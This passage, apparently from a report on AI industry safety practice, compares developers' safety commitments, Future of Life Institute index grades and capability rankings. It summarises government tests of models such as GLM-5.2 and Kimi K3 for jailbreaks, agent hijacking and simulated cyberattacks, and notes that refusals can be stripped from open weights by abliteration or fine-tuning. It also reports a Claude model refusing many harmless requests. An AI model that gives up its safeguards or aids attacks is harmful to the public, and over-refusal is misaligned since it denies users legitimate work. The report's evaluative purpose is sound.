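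Some evidence supports the claim about influence. Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy, and that California, New York and the European Union later began to require such documents. Anthropic calls this a "race to the top". But the same influence can also weaken other developers' commitments. Mowshowitz asks why anyone else should promise to pause if Anthropic will not.

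The argument also leaves out how Anthropic's presence affects the race. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, an extra team tends to make the leader less careful. For Anthropic to help overall, its influence on other companies' safety would have to outweigh the speed it adds to the competition. Nobody can observe how the AI industry would have developed without Anthropic, so informed people can agree on what the company has done and still disagree about whether it helps.

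On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that the statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and that the organisers also cite the decision to drop the pause. The signatories include the AI safety researcher Max Tegmark, who wants development to slow down, and people who want it to speed up. They agree about Anthropic's conduct but may not agree on what it should do instead.

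The statement exposes a weakness in Anthropic's argument, which could justify almost any step that keeps the company near the front. The argument would be easier to test if Anthropic named a level of danger at which it would stop even when a careless rival was just as advanced.

### Commitments and rank since 2023

Arena's user votes give a rough, independent measure of which developer led at the time of each change. Artificial Analysis revised its index in October 2026, so its current scores do not cover the whole period.

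| Date | Change in commitments | First on Arena |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic promises to pause if its safeguards fall behind | OpenAI |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind promises a hold or other protocols | OpenAI |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind makes a hold only a possibility | Google |
| April 2025 | OpenAI adds its clause about careless rivals | Google |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind's response plan no longer mentions a hold | Google and Anthropic, almost level |
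| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its promise to pause | Anthropic and Google, almost level |

Both promises were made while OpenAI was ahead, and they were weakened only after it had lost first place. This fits the prediction that developers loosen commitments as leads shrink. Falling behind explains the pattern less well, because Google loosened its promise while its position was improving. If competition was the cause, having close rivals seems to have mattered more than rank.

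But these are only four changes at three companies that read each other's policies. If OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed Anthropic in adopting frameworks, companies may also have followed each other in weakening them.

Other things changed during the same years. In 2023 the dangerous capabilities were distant, so a promise to stop on reaching them hardly constrained a developer. By 2026 the same promise could have blocked a company's next product, even without a close rival. Since January 2026, California has also required large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, which gives their lawyers a reason to remove strict promises. Anthropic and OpenAI now publish separate documents for their legal obligations, though OpenAI still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach.

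A change in a written commitment is also different from a change in investment, and outsiders can follow commitments far more easily than the work behind them. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to research on controlling AI systems smarter than people. Less than a year later it dissolved the team responsible, and Fortune, citing unnamed sources, reported that the team had never received its share. In August 2026 OpenAI accepted the use of a large amount of computing power for monitoring that its framework had not specified.

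## Second-tier AI developers: what they test, publish and leave out

Most second-tier developers never made the promises to pause that the leading developers weakened. By June 2026, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai had not published a safety framework. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index compares these companies with the leaders, and its July 2026 edition grades nine developers.

### How the index works

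The index has 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. Existential safety covers a company's plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The institute's staff collected company documents, news reports and benchmark results up to 3 June. They also sent each company 35 questions on topics such as outside testing and whistleblower protection.

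The table adds the scores from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), which did not cover Mistral. The table also includes xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Seven outside experts graded the companies from A to F, each in the areas they knew. They applied a fixed standard, so every company could have earned an A, and each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades within each area and then across all six, counting an A as 4, a C as 2 and an F as 0.

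| Company | Score, December 2025 | Score, July 2026 | Published a safety framework | Answered the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | No | Yes |
| Alibaba | 0.98 | 0.87 | No | No |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | No | No |
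| Mistral | – | 0.33 | No | No |

All three leaders scored well above everyone else, as the industry findings predict. The widest gap between adjacent developers in the 2026 ranking is between Google DeepMind and Meta.

The gap varies by area. In risk assessment, the three leaders each received a C+, while Z.ai and Alibaba received an F. In current harms, which relies mostly on benchmark results and recorded incidents, Z.ai and Alibaba received a C−, just below OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which received a C. The two Chinese companies therefore look much worse on what they publish about their tests than on how their models behave. The institute acknowledges that when a company discloses little, it cannot easily tell whether the company also does little safety work.

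Leading developers sometimes disclose little too. Anthropic was one of six companies that sent no report for Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The others included Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI.

### Tests for dangerous abilities

The institute also listed which dangers each company had tested its main model for. Anthropic had nine biology experts and two chemistry experts test whether its model could help with weapons. OpenAI compared its model's answers with those of PhD scientists. Meta's tests placed its Muse Spark model in the "high risk" category for chemical and biological weapons, so Meta added safeguards, which it judged had lowered the risk to moderate or less. xAI published results on biology and hacking but did not assign its model a risk level.

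DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral did not mention tests for biological, chemical or hacking dangers in the documents for their models. Z.ai reported that its GLM-5 model scored 43.2% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find vulnerabilities in real software, but it presented this as a measure of ability and did not assess the risk. Assessing it would have required working out what a criminal could do with that ability, which takes expert time and does not help sell the model.

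### Safety rank and capability rank

If competitive position explains safety work, companies with better models should have higher safety scores. MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026) reproduces the Artificial Analysis capability scores as of 7 June, four days after the institute stopped collecting evidence. The table uses each company's best model.

| Company | Capability score | Capability rank | Safety rank |
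|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 61.4 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 60.2 | 2 | 2 |
| Google | 57.2 | 3 | 3 |
| Alibaba | 56.6 | 4 | 6 |
| xAI | 53.2 | 5 | 7 |
| Meta | Muse Spark not listed | 6 (estimate) | 4 |
| DeepSeek | 51.5 | 7 | 8 |
| Z.ai | 51.4 | 8 | 5 |
| Mistral | 39.2 | 9 | 9 |

A rank correlation is 1 if two lists have the same order, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. Here, the squared differences between each company's two ranks add up to 22, so the correlation for nine companies is 1 − 6 × 22 / (9 × 80), or 0.82. Meta's place is uncertain, but putting it anywhere from fourth to ninth gives a correlation between 0.65 and 0.90.

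That is a strong correlation, but most of it comes from the three leaders, which head both lists in the same order. Among the other six companies the correlation is only 0.37, and a random order would match at least that well about one time in four. The figures therefore suggest a gap between the frontier companies and the rest, but they don't show that safety work declines with each step down the capability ranking.

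A comparison of nine companies cannot separate the effect of capability from the effects of other traits the leaders share, such as an American parent company and years of experience with safety frameworks. The result also depends on which companies the institute graded. It did not grade the Chinese companies MiniMax and Xiaomi, which had more capable models than xAI and DeepSeek in June.

### Companies whose position changed

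Following the same company over time is a better test. Between the two editions, Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Only 0.19 points had separated fourth place from eighth in December, so small changes in score could have reordered these companies. But xAI lost 0.52 points, while each of the leaders lost 0.07 or less.

Some of these movements may come from changes to the index. The institute added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, and the panel lost two experts and gained one. These changes probably explain little of xAI's fall. Both indicators belong to current harms, where xAI already had an F, while its grades fell in governance (from D to F) and information sharing (from C to D). xAI did not answer the survey, and the reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. Its framework also did not specify who could stop a release.

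Meta published a more detailed safety framework, ran more tests and offered rewards to outsiders who found flaws that could lead to a catastrophe. It improved in four of the six graded areas, but its grade for current harms fell.

Meta's and xAI's popularity with users changed in the same directions as their safety work. MUFG's *The Evolution of Global AI LM Rankings* (2026), a bank's summary of Arena's user votes, lists the top five models each July. In 2025 an xAI model ranked third and Meta had none on the list. A year later a Meta model ranked fifth and xAI had none. This fits the idea that companies do more safety work as they approach the front.

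Another measure of position weakens that conclusion. xAI was still ahead of Meta on the Intelligence Index in July 2026, by 54 points to 51, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). Meta's safety work also began before its recovery. The Future of Life Institute called Meta's new framework promising in December 2025, about four months before Meta released Muse Spark. Meta may have prepared the framework in anticipation of its return to the frontier, but its later success cannot have led to the framework. The reviewers also noticed that Meta's attitude to risk changed under new leadership.

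DeepSeek does not fit the pattern. When the institute chose its companies in April 2026, DeepSeek had no model among the ten best. Later that month it released V4 Pro, which scored 52 on the Intelligence Index when the best model scored 60, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). The institute graded DeepSeek on V4, and its safety score fell by 0.55, the largest drop of any company. A follower that is catching up may put its effort into capabilities rather than safety.

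### What independent tests found

Researchers can test models directly, regardless of what companies publish. *FORTRESS* (2025) measured how much potentially dangerous help models gave in response to adversarial requests about weapons, crime and other threats to public safety. A higher score means more risk. DeepSeek-R1 had the worst score, 78. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14, though it also refused many harmless requests.

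Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 66, closer to DeepSeek's score than to Anthropic's, and a month later it ranked first on Arena. Leading the market evidently did not ensure strong safeguards. Anthropic's newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet also gave more dangerous answers than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it refused fewer harmless requests. A developer that wants fewer complaints about refusals may accept that tradeoff.

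By 2026, some second-tier models refused openly harmful requests about as reliably as the leaders' models. Ubicloud, a cloud company, found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 was effectively tied with Anthropic's Claude on a set of common, publicly available safety benchmarks, which developers can train for. DeepSeek V4 Pro did much worse, averaging 79 out of 100, compared with 94 for Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3 Ultra.

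Government testers found that GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, was less likely to refuse hacking requests when their dangerous purpose was less obvious. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that the model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into breaking its rules. But when they gave it software tools and asked it to turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks, it refused none of the ten tasks. It also answered sensitive biological questions far more often than American models did, though less often than the other Chinese models in the comparison.

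GLM-5.2 was much better at resisting agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that the model reads for its user. None of 31 publicly known attacks worked. Hijacking mainly harms the customer, whereas help with a biological weapon harms strangers, so this result supports the prediction that developers protect their customers first. The model also refused openly malicious hacking requests, which supports the prediction less well because those requests threaten strangers too. Z.ai had published no safeguard or hijacking results of its own.

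Not all second-tier developers protect their customers this well. CAISI had earlier found DeepSeek's models more vulnerable to hijacking than the leading American ones.

In July 2026 the British and American government institutes jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. In a simulated company network with no defenders, it completed all 32 steps of an attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average. The most capable American models averaged step 28.5 with their outer safeguards switched off.

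Kimi K3 was therefore less dangerous than the best American models are without these safeguards, but the American companies do not offer their models to the public that way. The results appeared on 23 July, four days before Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights. Moonshot went ahead with the release, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

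Moonshot's Kimi K3 entered the Intelligence Index in third place, three points behind the leader. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that a US government science adviser accused Moonshot of training the model on the best answers from Anthropic's Fable. If that is true, Moonshot caught up partly by copying results, which is the more dangerous way to catch up according to some race models.

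### What a developer can still do after releasing the weights

A developer that keeps its model on its own computers can train it to refuse dangerous requests, run separate filters on questions and answers, and watch for suspicious users and close their accounts. If someone finds a way around these measures, the developer can change them for everyone within hours.

Most of these layers disappear when the developer publishes the weights. A user who runs the model on their own computer can leave out the filters, and the developer cannot see the user's prompts. The refusals remain at first, but users can remove them too. One method, abliteration, finds and disables the internal activity that makes a model refuse. Further training on a small number of harmful examples can have a similar effect. CAISI therefore treats its safeguard results for open-weight models as a lower bound on how easily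 people can misuse the models.

The developer of an open model can release a safer version later, but nobody has to switch to it. The Decoder reports that the British institute calls the growing hacking ability of open models a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". The institute estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025, so software companies have less time to fix vulnerabilities.

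An open-weight developer cannot reliably limit misuse after it publishes a model, so it has to take precautions beforehand, such as testing for longer, leaving dangerous material out of the training data or keeping the most capable version private. These precautions make it harder for a follower to compete, because many second-tier developers use free downloads to attract users who would otherwise choose a leader's model.

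Open weights also benefit safety because outsiders can check an open-weight model more thoroughly than a closed one. CAISI could download GLM-5.2 and test it on its own servers without Z.ai's permission. Before Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights, the British and American testers could run only some of their tests on it because of how Moonshot hosted it. But once the weights are out, the developer can no longer act on everything that outsiders find.

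### Moonshot removes hacking material

Three months after releasing Kimi K3, Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from the training text and reinforcement learning tasks for Kimi K3.1 Pro, InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026) reports. This is one of the few precautions that still work after a model is published. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without this precaution.

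*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the previous model scored 33%. The new model scored 48 points higher with the precaution and would have scored 57.5 points higher without it. Moonshot thus gave up about a sixth of the improvement and still released a model that was far better at hacking than the previous one.

Still, Moonshot measured a danger to strangers and reduced it before release, which shows that some second-tier developers do act on such dangers. It also published what it gave up to do so, which few companies do. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) calls Moonshot's account of the method frank and unusual for a product launch, but notes that nobody outside the company could check the figures until the weights came out.

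Moonshot said it aimed not to publish weights that would raise the absolute limit of hacking ability. This rule depends on what rivals do, much like OpenAI's clause about careless competitors. As closed models get better at hacking, Moonshot can publish a more dangerous model without breaking its rule. Comparing its open model with closed ones also makes the open model look safer than it is, because the leaders can monitor and block users of their closed models. Anyone with enough computing power can also teach an open model the missing skills, though this takes more work than removing its refusals.

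Moonshot may also have had a legal motive. InternetUA reports that a week earlier China had proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malicious software and restricting exports of tools that find vulnerabilities automatically. Publishing a model's weights makes it available abroad at once. The July test had also drawn public attention to Kimi K3's safeguards. Neither pressure depends on Moonshot's rank, so its decision does not show that followers become more careful without outside pressure.

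### Money, national rules and founders' beliefs

The second tier's low safety scores do not follow wealth closely, so lack of money does not fully explain them. Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI, while Alibaba is one of China's largest companies. Their safety scores are almost identical, and only Z.ai answered the survey. Investors also valued Z.ai at about $65 billion by July 2026, so it could probably have raised money for more testing. Meta fits that explanation better, since it is very rich and has the best score outside the top three. In China, computing power may matter more than money, because American export controls limit access to the best chips and computing time used for testing can't be used for training.

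National rules affect both what companies do and what they publish. Chinese law requires safety assessments before a public launch, labels on AI-generated content and refusals of certain requests. The Future of Life Institute reports that fines can reach 50 million yuan or 5% of revenue. But no binding national rule requires developers to assess the most extreme dangers. A draft standard from Shanghai lists biological weapons, deception and self-replication among the worrying abilities, but the only tests it requires are of whether a model can help with cyberattacks.

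Chinese companies may therefore do work for regulators that the public never sees, and an index based mainly on public documents will miss some of it. The institute gave its reviewers a summary of Chinese law to reduce this problem. DeepSeek scored about half as much as Z.ai and Alibaba, which are subject to the same national rules, so those rules cannot explain the difference.

Mistral came last even though it is based in Paris and the EU has some of the world's most demanding AI rules, so strict local law is not enough to produce a high score. Those rules also apply to foreign companies that offer their models in the EU, and the European Commission could not yet fine developers of general AI models when the institute stopped collecting evidence. Mistral's competitive position explains its score better than its location does, because it was also last in capability by a wide margin. A weaker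 model may need fewer tests for extreme dangers, but the index does not adjust for this.

Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models and argued that businesses using its models can add the safety controls they need. Those controls address the businesses' own risks, but they don't stop a stranger from downloading the model and using it to cause harm. Mistral also did badly on safety benchmarks, which test the model itself.

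The reviewers found that Mistral's leaders consistently play down the dangers of advanced AI, so the founders' beliefs could explain both its low score and its lack of a framework. At other companies, leaders' statements are a poor guide to what the companies do. Musk supported a strict AI safety bill in California, but xAI received a failing grade. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that the chief executive of Z.ai signed a call to ban superintelligence until it is controllable and has public support. Seven months after the signing, Z.ai still had no published safety framework, and the reviewers gave it an F for existential safety.
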